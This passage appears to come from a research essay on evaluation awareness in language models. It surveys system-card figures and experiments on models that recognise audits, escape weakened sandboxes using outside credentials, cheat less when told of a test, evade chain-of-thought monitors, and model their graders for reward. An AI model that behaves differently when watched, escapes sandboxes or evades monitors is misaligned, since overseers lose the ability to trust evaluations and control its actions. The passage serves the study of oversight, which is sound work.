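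For Sonnet 5, Anthropic also tested how well the model can distinguish an audit from real use. It measured the model's activity along three directions, for testing, monitoring and behaving differently when observed, and averaged the scores. Separately, it asked the model to rate how likely each transcript was to be synthetic. Both methods separated fully invented conversations from real programming sessions. When the audit grew out of a real session, the activity scores did not separate the two, but the model's ratings did to some extent. For invented tasks in a real programming environment, only the ratings failed. The two methods also gave opposite results on which of two sets of real transcripts looked more like a test. Anthropic acknowledges that the activity scores may reflect unrelated concepts, and that a model answering a follow-up question may form a suspicion it didn't have before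 as it reasons about the answer.

The newest figures are the most relevant to whether models use the abstraction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes them from the card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 cover weak evidence and awareness that isn't connected to anything the model does, while 6 or higher means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. 43% of transcripts scored at least 6. cheema objects that the card barely indicates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

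Models' awareness of being tested makes good test results hard to interpret. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment), most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also voiced more suspicion of being tested than earlier Claude models, so it may have escaped less often because it recognised the test. But Opus 5.5 escaped in 3.3% of scenarios and had almost the same internal awareness score as Mythos 5.1, so evaluation awareness alone can't explain the difference between the two.

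An outside experiment found a more direct effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment. The models were also told about the test, and they may behave differently when they have to work out for themselves that they are being tested.

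OpenAI's November 2026 card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The new model was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests, which makes counts of how often it mentions being tested less reliable.

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens, a tool that could reveal that a model suspects it is being tested even if it never says so. As Bownds explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring how each pattern of activity affects later output, averaged over many contexts. For example, if each unit of activity in some direction raises the log-odds of writing "test"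 later on by 0.5 on average, and the activity in that direction is now 4, the lens would give "test" a score of roughly 2, even if the model never writes the word. But Gurnee and colleagues argue that most of a model's processing lies outside this set of reportable concepts, so failing to find a concept with the lens would not show that training had removed the abstraction.

### Suppressing the representation

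Anthropic has also subtracted the relevant directions from its models' activity during audits to test whether the models use the representation. In Opus 4.6, this modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the online notes on Mythos Preview, describes much the same result for that model, with little effect on deception or attempts to gain power. Even with the representation suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. In Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception and important omissions slightly more than in earlier models, though Anthropic still called the effect modest.

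These results show that the directions have an effect, but they may understate its size, because in Opus 4.6 the intervention reduced stated awareness of being tested much more than unstated awareness. The results may also reflect more than awareness of tests, since the directions Anthropic suppressed in Mythos Preview include those for monitoring and for behaving differently when observed.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, in which case it would be more likely to help with misuse in real life than the audits suggest. Or assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises malicious requests, in which case it would do the same with real users. If the second explanation is right, safety training has rewarded the abstraction of being tested.

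The direction of the effect varies between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that steering an 8-billion-parameter model towards "deployment" made it safer by 7.5 percentage points on harmful requests, while steering it towards "evaluation" made it less safe. Steering it in random directions had no effect. Knowing that a model represents being tested is therefore not enough to predict whether it will behave better or worse in tests.

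### Why a model of the grader can earn reward

This matters for step 4 because a model can earn reward by predicting what a grader will check, even without cheating. Suppose a coding task asks for a list of names in alphabetical order and doesn't mention blank entries, but a hidden test includes one. A model that predicts what the tests cover is more likely to handle the blank entry and pass. The reporter that predicts its raters' beliefs in the earlier diamond example gains reward in a similar way. OpenAI's researchers believe that metagaming helps models earn reward in many settings, so training may favour it. They saw very little successful reward hacking during the phase they studied, so if metagaming did increase reward there, it probably did so mostly through legitimate work.

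A small advantage could be enough. The rise from 2% to 20.6% multiplies the odds by about 12.7. With a KL penalty, an extra reward of Δ multiplies the odds of a behaviour by e^(Δ/β), so this rise corresponds to Δ = 2.5β. At β = 0.001, one of the published values mentioned earlier, that is an advantage of 0.0025, or one extra success in 400 attempts. (The scenarios in which OpenAI measured the rise were not part of training, so this only indicates the size of advantage that could matter.)

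Agents sometimes try to learn about the grader because that knowledge is useful. METR and Redwood Research investigated one such incident in August 2026. Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that an interest in how the scorer worked seemed to drive much of the agents' behavior.

Anthropic's suppression experiments counted misbehaviour and OpenAI's study counted remarks, so neither measured how much the abstraction contributes to reward. To measure that, developers would have to suppress the representation on training tasks and see whether the score falls. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related question, whether a model does the right thing because it expects a reward. It describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting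 a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and ordinary scores couldn't distinguish the two behaviours. The paper's method gives models contrasting beliefs to measure reward-seeking, which is a more controlled comparison than counting how often a model mentions its grader.
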